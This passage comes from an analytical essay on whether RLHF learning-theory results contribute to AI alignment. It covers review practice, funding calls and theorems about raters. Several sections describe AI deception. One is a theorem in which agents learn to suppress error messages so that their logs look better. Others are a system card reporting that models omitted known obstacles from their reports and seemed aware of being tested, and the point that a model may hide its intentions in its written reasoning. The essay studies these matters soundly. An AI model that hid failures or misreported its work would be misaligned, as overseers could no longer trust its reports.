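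Judging assumptions by the norms of the field is harder to defend when a paper claims an application. In 2020, the first reviewer of Xu and colleagues' paper asked whether it compared its bounds fairly with those for ordinary reinforcement learning, because it assumed that each state can occur at only one step. Under this assumption, a robot that can stand on any of 16 squares at any of 20 steps would have 320 states instead of 16. The authors replied that earlier papers had made the same assumption. This answers the question about fairness, since the bounds on both sides include the restriction, but it would not help someone who wants to know how large the bound is for her robot. Similarly, assuming Bradley–Terry raters makes a bound easy to compare with other bounds, but the assumption's popularity among theorists is no evidence that raters satisfy it.

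The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which publishes many papers of this kind, asks reviewers whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports a submission's claims, and whether some of its readers would be interested in the findings. Authors don't have to show that their work is important to the whole field, so they have less reason to connect a regret bound to a large practical problem. If a reviewer objects that the theorem does not align anything with human values, the authors can delete that claim and keep the rest of the paper. At a conference that also scores significance, deleting it might lower the paper's score.

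A journal can also have authors state the limits of each contribution. *Reinforcement Learning Journal* has them list their contributions with notes on context. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying study preference-based reinforcement learning when the learner doesn't know the curve that relates score differences to win rates. This partly addresses the 2020 reviewer's wish for a broader family of models. They report that their method can outperform methods that assume the Bradley–Terry model when that assumption is wrong. Formulas generated the comparisons in their tests, and the context note describes the experiments as "proof-of-concept support for the theoretical claims" and not as a definitive test with people. With a note like this on the first page, a reviewer doesn't have to work out what the experiments are for, and readers are less likely to mistake them for evidence about raters.

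### Common complaints and expert disagreement

Reviewers throughout machine learning complain about unrealistic assumptions and inflated claims. For *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected reviews and authors' replies from OpenReview to train a language model to write more useful reviews. They kept 15,819 papers, submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023 and to EMNLP, a language processing conference, in 2023. They developed 17 categories from a sample of about 500 criticisms with a language model's help, and people then revised the categories. Three annotators who sorted 100 criticisms into these categories mostly agreed with one another.

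Several categories fit the papers on RLHF theory. One covers assumptions that are unrealistic, too strong or violated in practice. "Theory–practice misalignment" covers a disconnect between the analysis and the experiments, including cases where the assumptions do not hold in practice. Others cover unsupported or overstated claims, weak motivation and framing, and limited practical relevance. The first reviewer's comment about real people would fall under assumptions, and the third reviewer's comment under motivation.

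A correct theorem with a misleading introduction is harder to classify. If a theorist states her assumptions openly and includes no experiments, a reviewer may find no flawed assumption and no experiment that conflicts with the theory. A reviewer who thinks the result does not bear on alignment could still call the claim overstated, but this requires knowing enough about alignment to notice the problem.

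Reviewers raise such objections often enough that researchers have named categories for them, but the categories don't show how often reviewers raise them about RLHF theory. Most of the reviews also predate the wave of papers on the subject. Ma and colleagues test their model on a benchmark that includes only criticisms the authors had answered with a concrete revision, such as adding an experiment or narrowing a claim. This excludes fundamental conceptual disagreements. A criticism of an overstated sentence about human values could qualify if the authors agreed to change the sentence, but a standing dispute about whether dueling bandits are a good model of RLHF would not. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether an automated reviewer can judge the framing.

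Even specialists in AI safety often disagree about which research is valuable. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to judge proposals for safety research, then used their preferences to build a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals, with one preferred in each pair. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores, and the benchmark includes only labels they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would still agree with the benchmark only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

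Agreement about ordinary conference submissions might be lower than 77%, because no one removes the close calls, or higher, because reviewers have more time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Baig and colleagues also asked which empirical research proposal was better, not whether a theorem was relevant to safety. Still, if safety researchers often disagree about which safety project is better, the reception of a theorist's claim to have contributed to alignment will probably depend on who reviews it. Language models can't yet settle such disagreements, since the best result Baig and colleagues report is 60%, for Anthropic's Fable 5.

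### Separate reviewer pools and a track for critiques

Jha and colleagues argue that the different meanings of "alignment" compete. They therefore recommend that authors state which system they want to align and with what, and that large conferences divide alignment submissions into subareas with separate reviewer pools. As evidence that the subareas are different fields of expertise, they cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite others in their own community.

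Under this proposal, an author who writes that her regret bound helps to align AI would have to choose a subarea. If she means that the bound could make chatbots follow instructions better, her reviewers would know how developers train chatbots. If she means that it could help keep superhuman systems under control, her reviewers would know what that requires, and might well tell her that a bound on regret against raters' hidden scores is a small part of it. The vaguest claims would be harder to defend, and having to choose a subarea might be enough to make some authors drop them.

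The citation study can also support an argument against separate reviewer pools. If each community already reads mainly its own work, separate pools would give outsiders even fewer chances to question what insiders take for granted. Reviewers in a pool for RLHF might all accept that Bradley–Terry scores are a reasonable picture of what people want, while a social choice theorist or a survey researcher would not. Roytburg and Miller themselves proposed bringing the two literatures together. Jha and colleagues consider that premature, but they also warn against treating their three meanings as the only ones. A reviewer who understands loss of human control may also be unable to check a bandit proof. For a theory paper, pairing a reviewer who can check the proof with one who knows the claimed application would be more useful.

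Some mistakes are found only after publication. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that reviewers are mostly unpaid and have a few weeks at most, and that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. The large conferences have no regular way to attach a correction to a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues want these conferences to accept peer-reviewed critiques and link each one to the paper it criticizes.

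One of their examples comes from the early work on RLHF. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for "best-of-$n$" sampling, in which a developer has the model write $n$ answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The formula gives the KL divergence between the resulting distribution of answers and the original one as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Later researchers relied on the formula to study how models exploit errors in a reward model, but theorists have since proved that it gives only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has two equally likely answers and the developer keeps the best of 100 samples, she almost always gets the better answer. The true divergence is then about 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6. The error is small when every possible answer has a probability much lower than one in $n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. This is typical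 of long texts, so the earlier findings may still hold. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked.

They also want the track to cover papers whose results are correct but presented misleadingly. Their example is a group of papers predicting that AI models would rapidly get worse as they trained on text written by earlier models. The prediction followed from the assumption that each new model trains only on the output of the previous one. When other researchers mixed in real data, the decline mostly disappeared. A critic could examine a theorem about RLHF in the same way, by checking how much of the claimed application holds under more realistic assumptions. Shi and colleagues' work on reward models that can't represent the true reward is already close to this, although they present it as new theory.

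Conferences already accept strong critiques in their main tracks, but Schaeffer and colleagues say these have a harder time in review because reviewers are often indifferent to the paper under criticism. To discourage petty or hostile submissions to the separate track, they would require critiques to address a paper's central claims and would give its authors a chance to respond. This safeguard is reasonable, but it would exclude most of the overstatements described here, which amount to a sentence or two in an abstract or conclusion. Zhu and colleagues' claim to justify the success of ChatGPT might be central enough to deserve a published reply. A reviewer who asks the author to change a stray phrase about human values before publication would do more good than a published reply to it, with much less work.

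## Whether the results bear on AI alignment

Theorists who put "alignment" in an introduction rarely argue for the word. A defender could make the case for them like this:

1. RLHF is a standard method for aligning language models.
2. The theorems describe the statistical core of RLHF, the step from people's comparisons to a reward and then to a policy.
3. Anyone who improves our understanding of a method's core contributes to the method's purpose.

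If alignment means task reliability, the first premise is true, since developers use RLHF to make models do what people ask. The second is true of only some theorems. It fits results on fixed batches and KL penalties better than bounds that penalize a learner for showing a paid rater two poor answers. The third holds if a developer can act on the theorists' findings. For example, she can distrust a high score that rests on two comparisons, as Zhu and colleagues' theorem suggests, or avoid the exploration method that Li and Yan proved can get stuck. Either choice should give her a model that people prefer. So the argument works for task reliability, provided the problem in the theorem resembles real training.

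Social judiciousness requires two more premises: that the raters speak for everyone the system affects, and that harm to society is visible in the answers they compare. The second is often false. Suppose a million students ask a chatbot to improve their essays, and it nudges them all toward the same style. Each student may be happy with her essay, and a rater comparing two versions of one essay wouldn't notice that the students' essays have become alike. Jha and colleagues describe such concerns as being about a deployed system in its social setting, whereas a theorem about RLHF describes only the policy.

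Anyone who argues that these results help avoid AI takeover has to assume that raters can recognize dangerous behaviour, that training against it removes it instead of hiding it, and that both remain true once systems are more capable than their raters. The InstructGPT team made a remark that supports a weaker claim, that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. A theorem could improve that building block, but its value for avoiding takeover would depend on whether the rest of the proposal works.

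### When one kind of alignment works against another

Jha and colleagues give examples to support their claim that the meanings of alignment compete. A model trained to state fewer falsehoods is more useful and spreads less misinformation. But someone worried about AI takeover may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could be better at deceiving its overseers. A developer might also train a model to keep objectionable thoughts out of its written reasoning. The reasoning would look better, but the model might only have learned to hide its intentions.

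They trace these conflicts partly to different threats. Very competent systems pose a danger of takeover, while many social harms come from systems that are not competent enough. The conflicts also arise because a developer can check whether a model does a given task but can't list everything it shouldn't do. A theorem that halves the number of comparisons RLHF needs is neutral between these goals, because it lets developers train whatever behaviour the raters reward with fewer comparisons.

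Jha and colleagues consider the objection that a single broad ideal could include all three meanings. They answer that no such ideal can exist if a change that helps with one meaning hurts another. This does not follow. A bigger engine may make a car faster and less safe, but a car can still be both fast and safe. A more modest objection is that the meanings rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some work, such as filtering training data, helps with several of them, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the meanings are broadly compatible.

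It isn't clear why the burden should fall only on that side. Jha and colleagues themselves list as an open question whether reducing false statements measurably increases the capabilities a model would need to scheme. They have shown how conflicts could arise, but not how often they do or how large they are. They answer a third objection, that their case needs data, by saying that researchers must distinguish the concepts before they can measure anything. This defends the distinctions well, but it doesn't support any claim about how often conflicts occur.

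### The objection that feedback is the problem

A critic can accept that the theorems help systems perform tasks reliably and still think they miss what is hard about alignment. Most of the theorems assume that a true reward exists and that people's comparisons reveal it, apart from random noise. But much alignment research starts from the worry that people's judgements are mistaken, that a system could manipulate them, or that these judgements are the wrong target.

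The last of these worries is the subject of work by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticize what they call the preferentist approach, a group of four views:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- A rational agent maximizes expected utility.
- Aligning a system with one person means satisfying her preferences.
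- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

They cite Zhu and colleagues' 2023 paper among the work on RLHF that makes the first assumption. They object that people's errors are systematic as well as random. For example, the wording of a choice affects what people pick, and people misjudge small probabilities. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that shows how badly a learner can go wrong when it tries to infer people's biases along with their values. Suppose a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability $\sigma(s(r_1 - r_2))$, as in Gölz and colleagues' model, where $s$ is her decisiveness and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers' rewards. Reversing the signs of all three leaves every probability unchanged. Someone who picks the answer she values more 73% of the time therefore produces the same data as someone with the opposite values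 who picks the answer she values less 73% of the time. Theorists reasonably rule out the second person by assuming that $s$ is positive. Less extreme cases are harder to exclude. If raters choose confident answers, a learner can't tell from the comparisons alone whether they value confidence or mistake it for accuracy.

Another objection is that a person may have no single scale on which to weigh her values. Suppose a rater can't say whether an honest but hurtful reply is better than a kind but evasive one. If she picks each half of the time, the fitted model gives them equal scores. Correcting a typo in the kind reply should then make it slightly better than the honest one. But if she has no common scale for honesty and kindness, she still can't say which reply is better.

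Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as being a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. They still see a place for reward learning in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Many of the theorems could still apply, because the mathematics is the same if raters judge which answer better meets an agreed standard and a single score can represent how well an answer meets it. But theorists could no longer justifiably call that score "human values". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that they cover many topics briefly and don't aim to settle any of them.

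### What a developer now counts as misalignment

The critic can also cite a different kind of evidence, OpenAI's recent safety tests. The alignment chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, covers obeying restrictions, avoiding deceptive interactions with users, and behaviour in realistic work environments. OpenAI called the model better aligned than an earlier one because it was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier model.

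In November, OpenAI released two successors, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented as models for demanding professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Astra, the larger of the two, also showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested.

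Suppose an agent can't find a file it needs, works around the missing file, and reports that the job is done. A rater who saw everything would mark this down, and an accurate reward model would learn to do the same, but a rater who saw only the report might prefer it to an honest one. Whether the theorems bear on this failure depends on whether the rater sees what she is judging, which most of them assume. This doesn't show that preference training caused the omissions in OpenAI's tests.

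Theorists can correctly reply that every theory starts with a simplified model. That is a good reason to publish a theorem that assumes ideal raters, but a weaker reason to advertise it as progress on alignment, because the benefit to alignment depends on later work that relaxes the assumption.

Theorists can also reply that exact limits in the easy case help us understand the hard one. This is true of lower bounds and counterexamples. If a method can fail when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, it has no general guarantee for a larger class of raters that includes them. Positive guarantees don't carry over this way, and introductions usually emphasize them. The best reply is that some theorists have dropped the assumption that raters follow the model perfectly and proved results without it.

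### Raters who see only part of the work

In 2017, researchers developing RLHF trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Some evaluators thought the hand had succeeded when it had only moved between the ball and the camera. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a theorem about this kind of mistake. In its model, the system has access to the full state of its environment, but the rater sees only an observation, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what happened and compares two logs by the reward she expects given that belief. The developer then fits a reward model as if the rater had seen the full state.

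The main example is an agent that installs software. It can install a package normally, skip it, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, skipping it is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −1 and a hidden failure is worth −2. Installation succeeds 60% of the time. When the log is blank, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, so she values a blank log at −0.2.

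| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Skips the package | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.20 | 0.52 |

The worst option looks best to the rater, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of 0.52 more precise, and a pessimistic method's lower bound would approach the same wrong number. In this example, the agent stops hiding errors only if the rater thinks a blank log conceals a failure at least half of the time.

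The general result compares the best policy under the true reward with the one that looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues define a policy's overestimation error $E^+$ as the average amount by which the rater overrates what it does, counting zero when she doesn't. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the same for underrating. If $J$ is a policy's true average reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is the average in the rater's eyes, then

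$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

Unless one policy is best by both measures, moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ therefore increases, so $E^+$ must rise or $E^-$ must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in $E^+$ deceptive inflation. In the example, $E^+$ rises from 0 to 0.72.

They call the second outcome overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real value to make its good work visible. For example, suppose a package manager prints nothing when it succeeds, and a suspicious rater takes silence to mean that the agent didn't install the package. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read.

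The theorem requires each state to produce a fixed observation, and it assumes unlimited comparisons and no KL penalty. It doesn't require the error to be large, so a trivial exaggeration counts as deceptive inflation, and it doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues distinguish their result from deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share people's goals while it plans to take over. The theorem is therefore mainly about task reliability, but it is also relevant to takeover avoidance, because a system that learns to hide errors is harder to oversee whatever its aims. Lang and colleagues also argue that the same problem affects DPO, which fits the same misleading judgements.

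They then ask whether a developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could correct for the rater's limited view. Sometimes this is possible. In the example with long logs, the rater's comparisons contain enough information to recover the true reward, up to a constant. In the example with hidden errors, they don't, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater thinks that the agent suppressed errors in 10% of the successes she sees. If both kinds of success are worth 1, she values the log at 1. She would also value it at 1 if an ordinary success were worth 0 and one with suppressed errors were worth 10. No comparison of logs can distinguish these two rewards, and an agent trained on the second would suppress errors.

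In four small simulated settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these three to luck, since their theory left the reward ambiguous there. They also prove that when the reward is not ambiguous, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs about thousands of lines of logs. Paying for full inspections of some of the agent's work, an alternative they mention, is more realistic. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did, but it would have to answer truthfully, and nobody has solved how to ensure that.

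Although the mathematics is not specific to language models and would also apply to a robot or a human contractor, it is accurate to present the theorem as work on AI alignment. The theorem concerns a way RLHF produces behaviour nobody wants, and developers now test for behaviour that closely resembles it.

### Raters who are wrong in the same direction

Dropping the assumption of reliable feedback doesn't guarantee a sound result. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper with placeholders where its figures should be, studies feedback that is systematically biased on a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts. There are two possible worlds, whose rewards differ only on those prompts. In one, raters favour the truly better answer with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. In the other, they favour it with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. The paper derives a lower bound on the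 loss of any method that asks at most $n$ questions:

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon),$$

where $\gamma$ is the cost of following the wrong world's policy. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound falls by a factor of about 57 after 1,000 questions. Gaikwad also claims that a developer who can identify the biased prompts can learn which world she is in by taking a majority vote on them. To cut the expected loss to a tenth of $\gamma$, she would need about 2,300 questions.

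The second claim fails in the paper's own example, where each prompt has two answers. Suppose answer A is better in the first world and raters choose it 60% of the time. In the second world the rewards are reversed, so B is better, but raters still choose A 60% of the time. Both worlds produce identical data, as with the two people of opposite values, so the developer can't tell them apart however many votes she collects. The proof uses how often raters are right, which she can't observe. Whatever she does, she loses at least $\gamma/2$ in one of the worlds. The lower bound is therefore true but much too weak, and the proposed remedy doesn't work. To tell the worlds apart, she needs evidence free of the raters' bias, such as expert checks on some of the biased prompts.

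### Average losses and rare disasters

Even with perfect feedback, most of the guarantees are about averages. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that ordinary AI research rewards good average performance, while alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes, including those that are rare, extreme or provoked by an adversary. A 0.1% failure rate might be excellent in most of AI, but those failures could include a catastrophe.

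Learning theorists often prove worst-case bounds, but the worst case usually ranges over possible rewards or environments, and the loss they bound is still an average over prompts. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.001, whatever the true reward is. The policy could still fail completely on one prompt in 1,000. Over a million conversations, that would be about 1,000 failures, and an attacker who found the bad prompts could cause a failure every time. Because rewards are bounded, a catastrophe also counts as a loss of at most 1, hardly worse than a useless answer to an important question.

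This problem comes from the quantity that the theorems bound, and a theorist could bound a different one, such as the probability that the loss exceeds some threshold. Proofs also have an advantage over tests, because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Navaie acknowledges that no finite set of tests can cover every input to a general-purpose model.

Navaie also coded ten alignment papers, four of them on RLHF, as a pilot for a larger study. Four of the ten (40%) reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person did all the coding, and the 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from 17% to 69%. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about alignment research in general and almost none about RLHF theory.

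### Four questions to ask of a paper

A reader can test a claim about alignment by asking what the author wants to align, with what, under which assumption, and which training decision would change if the theorem is right. The first two questions come from Jha and colleagues. Here are the answers for four results:

| Result | What it would align, and with what | Main assumption | Training decision |
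|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues on pessimism | A policy, with raters' scores | All raters share one reward, linear in known features | Distrust high scores that rest on few comparisons |
| Gölz and colleagues on distortion | A policy, with users' average utility | Users choose by their own utilities, with random mistakes | Record who made each comparison, or replace the single reward |
| Lang and colleagues on partial observation | An agent, with the rater's true reward | The rater judges by what she expects, given the log | Pay for full inspections of some of the agent's work |
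| Li, Yi and colleagues on stability | A policy, with a reward that the learner already knows | The reward is linear in known features | None about human feedback |

An author with no answer to the fourth question may still have a good theorem about learning from comparisons, and she could introduce it as one.

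## Funding calls, conference topics and the choice of research problems

An author who could present a theorem as a result about learning from comparisons might still mention alignment because a funder pays for work on it or a conference invites papers on it. Calls for proposals and calls for papers show what funders and conferences asked for and when, but not how any particular author responded.

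### Money for alignment theory

The clearest invitation to learning theorists came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By 20 February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. More than 800 teams applied, and 60 won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists learning theory, mathematics, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields. UK AISI had planned another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely.

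The Alignment Project can't have started the fashion for RLHF in theory papers, because it opened in 2025 and Zhu, Zhan and their colleagues were already presenting theorems as results about RLHF in 2023. It may help to sustain the fashion, and earlier grants from other funders may have contributed to it.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* appeals to researchers who may never have thought about alignment, and its *Our priority research areas* sorts the open questions by discipline and encourages anyone who sees a connection to their own research to apply. Theorists therefore had a financial reason to look for a link between alignment and what they already studied, but they also had to defend that link. UK AISI assessed every application for relevance, and its staff worked with shortlisted applicants on their "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead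 to the intended benefit. This process tested claimed applications more strictly than conferences usually do for theory papers.

The goals are also more specific than "human values". A project has to help prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, or help design systems that don't attempt them. Of the three meanings of alignment, these goals are closest to takeover avoidance, whereas most RLHF theorems are about task reliability.

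### The problems that funders name

RLHF theory overlaps mainly with two of the eight areas in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda. One covers preference learning and the oversight of systems whose work people can't easily judge, and the other covers reward hacking. The remaining six include how a model changes during training, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, and whether it develops goals of its own.

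The problem that most closely matches existing theorems is about hidden rewards. People care about things that a system never observes directly, such as suffering or biodiversity. In this problem, the true reward depends on a hidden state of the world, and the system gets only observations and a few comparisons. UK AISI asks when such data determine the reward and how much data the system needs. It also asks whether, if the reward stays ambiguous, the system can find upper and lower limits tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

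Lang and colleagues partly answered the first question. Their example of an agent that installs software also shows what the limits might look like. The rater valued the log of a successful installation at 1, and thought that the agent had suppressed error messages in 10% of the successes she saw. If an ordinary success is worth $a$ and one with suppressed errors is worth $b$, her comparisons reveal only that

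$$0.9\,a + 0.1\,b = 1.$$

On its own, this leaves $b$ open. If the developer also knows that every reward lies between −2 and 2, then $a$ must lie between about 0.89 and 1.33, but $b$ could still be anything from −2 to 2. An agent that judges each outcome by its lowest possible value would therefore prefer the ordinary success. Zhu and colleagues applied the same pessimism to answers with too few comparisons, but here the caution has to be permanent because more comparisons would not help.

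Other problems on the agenda are further from RLHF theory. UK AISI points out that training on new data as it arrives bounds only average-case regret, so single errors can still occur, and it wants guarantees for settings where one error could do great harm. It also asks for low regret in environments with "traps", or mistakes that nobody can undo, even when the learner's model of the environment is wrong. The bandit model of a chatbot has no traps, because a bad response does not affect later prompts. UK AISI suggests password guessing as a test. Suppose a system has one chance to enter a four-digit code, and a wrong guess locks it out for good. A bandit algorithm learns by trying options that may be bad, so it has a 99.99% chance of being locked out on its first try. No algorithm can do better without some help, such as a person it can ask, so a useful theorem would have to establish how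 much help is enough.

UK AISI explained in a LessWrong post that it had deliberately chosen areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, so the absence of ordinary regret bounds from the agenda doesn't mean that it considers them worthless.

The AI Alignment Project has also funded work close to the RLHF theorems. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of the grants. One project, led by John Duchi with Benjamin Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, will study what data a system needs to reflect honest human preferences, a question that would be familiar to a theorist who had worked on dueling bandits. The other, led by Van Roy, will model how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk.

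The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, in Berkeley, began a special year on language models in 2024 and ran the second half with IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. IVADO lists trustworthiness, interpretability and safety among the themes. A joint workshop in April 2025 covered reinforcement learning perspectives on safety and "theoretical frameworks for ensuring AI alignment", according to IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*. Afterwards, IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) described the aim as keeping "superintelligent language models" safe, ethical and aligned with human values. These themes are much broader than the theorems about raters and regret, and a workshop's influence on what people study next is harder to trace than a grant's.

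### What conferences ask for

Conference topic lists have changed much less than paper introductions. COLT listed 23 topics for 2026, including reinforcement learning, active learning and game theory, but not alignment or human feedback. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* also lists neither, and its nearest topics are human interaction in AI systems and the socio-technical aspects of AI. The 2026 AISTATS call mentions safety under ethical and trustworthy machine learning. ICLR put safety under societal considerations, next to fairness and privacy, in both 2023 and 2025.

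A theorist could therefore submit a dueling-bandit paper to any of these conferences without mentioning alignment, and the published topics gave her no obvious reason to mention it. The topic lists are a limited guide, because they are not exhaustive and submission forms may use finer categories.

The new vocabulary is easier to find in workshops and special tracks, which organizers can add without revising the main call. In July 2025, ICML hosted the *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*. The *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* announced a separate track at the 2026 meeting of AAAI, a general AI conference. *Learning in an Agentic World* (Sharma, 2026) announced a June 2026 COLT workshop that invited AI safety researchers along with economists and learning theorists. People who already worked on these subjects probably proposed most of the events, so the events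 are better evidence that the framing had spread than that conferences spread it.

### From paid raters to automatic checks

The problems theorists studied changed after 2022. The KL penalty became part of the formal problem, coverage by the reference policy became a central condition, and social choice theorists took up disagreement among raters. The claim that RLHF caused these changes is an inference, but a fairly safe one for the KL penalty, which comes directly from RLHF's training objective.

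In 2023, Nathan Lambert, who had worked on RLHF at Hugging Face, compared published research with industry practice in *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*. His account of industry practice is based on what he calls rumours. He believed that OpenAI and probably other large companies relied heavily on offline reinforcement learning, which uses only existing data, and he noted that recent RLHF papers paid it little attention. He had found 75 ICLR submissions that mentioned RLHF, too many to be worth reading one by one.

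The papers Lambert listed were mostly empirical. Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues had both proved guarantees for fixed batches that year, which brought theorists closer to the practice he described. If the rumours were right, theory was for once ahead of the experimental literature on this point.

Lambert also complained that RLHF involved no real exploration. Each answer counted as a single action, and companies explored only by paying people to write new data. He thought training over whole conversations would be more interesting, but that involving people would slow it almost to a halt.

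Theorists have since taken up exploration, as in the work of Xiong, Chen, Li and Yan and their colleagues, and developers have found a way to avoid relying on slow human raters for some tasks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Other developers also adopted automatically checkable rewards. A program can mark thousands of attempts in the time a person needs to compare two answers, so a model can learn from its own new attempts instead of a fixed batch.

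Much of the RLHF theory does not apply to this kind of training. There are no raters, so there is no Bradley–Terry model to get wrong and no disagreement to settle by voting. Results about the KL penalty, reward variance and coverage still apply. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for the penalized objective multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it succeeds about 96% of the time. But the learner has to find a right answer first, and a batch of 16 attempts contains one only 1.6% of the time. The original model's coverage of good answers therefore matters as much as it did with human comparisons, though the main constraint is now computation rather than the cost of raters. Partial observation also remains a problem, because a program can pass all its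 tests and still be wrong.

It is less clear that theorists have changed their framing a second time:

- Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper on exploration has RLHF in its title, although the authors had in mind questions with a single correct answer.
- *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) took the reward-variance bound that Razin and colleagues had presented in 2025 as a result about RLHF, and applied it to automatically checked tasks.
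- Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave the learner the true reward of every answer, which fits automatic checking better than human feedback, but they still presented their theorem as one about RLHF.

Only the second example moves to the new subject, and it extends an earlier result instead of renaming it. None of the three resembles the case of Zhan and colleagues, who changed their paper's title in 2023 but left its results alone. Three papers are too few to show how common any of this is, but nothing in them suggests that theorists dropped human feedback as soon as developers found something else. The older subject was also still commonly called alignment. In April 2026, INFORMS, a society for operations research, advertised a talk about RLHF as one on alignment from statistical and game-theoretic perspectives.

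### Should theorems explain current models?

If a theorem's value depends on its application, it can lose value when practice changes. A theorem about a training method is still true after developers abandon the method, but it explains less of what they do.

In the ICML position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that the field is too attached to higher benchmark scores and to theorems in idealized settings. He complains that such theorems "rarely issue observable predictions for real models". He would judge research by its ideas, meaning claims about how or why a system behaves as it does. An idea should predict a "signature", a pattern observable in a modern model, and researchers should then design an experiment to look for it. The experiment can be small, so researchers without much computing power can take part.

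Some RLHF theory already works like this. Agarwal and colleagues proposed that DPO's loss becomes so flat that training can drift far from the ideal policy. If so, curvature should be low and the gap between winning and losing answers should keep widening, and they measured both. Diaz-Rodriguez also wants researchers to test cases where the pattern should disappear. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* did this with two-word summaries, where a separate reward model should have lost its advantage and largely did. By comparison, a higher average benchmark score for ADPO shows little about why it works.

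The main danger is that researchers will find the patterns they hope for. Diaz-Rodriguez raises this objection and answers that clear predictions and negative controls can make a small experiment as rigorous as a benchmark. But he also allows exceptions and coarse trends, such as a quantity that is "usually increasing". Such loose predictions are hard to refute, so a theorist would need to decide in advance how many exceptions count as failure.

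He also reports the argument that some theory deserves to be valued even if it isn't meant to explain current models, because it advances the mathematics of learning or contributes to statistics and theoretical computer science. He accepts this as an important and legitimate aim and presents his own programme as an addition to it. The results of Gölz and colleagues are a good example, since they include new facts about voting that would be interesting even if comparisons weren't used to train chatbots.

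This defence justifies a theorem even after its application has disappeared, but it also makes an alignment framing unnecessary. An author can't use it to answer the complaint that she promises too much in her introduction, because it justifies only the mathematics.

### When proofs become cheap

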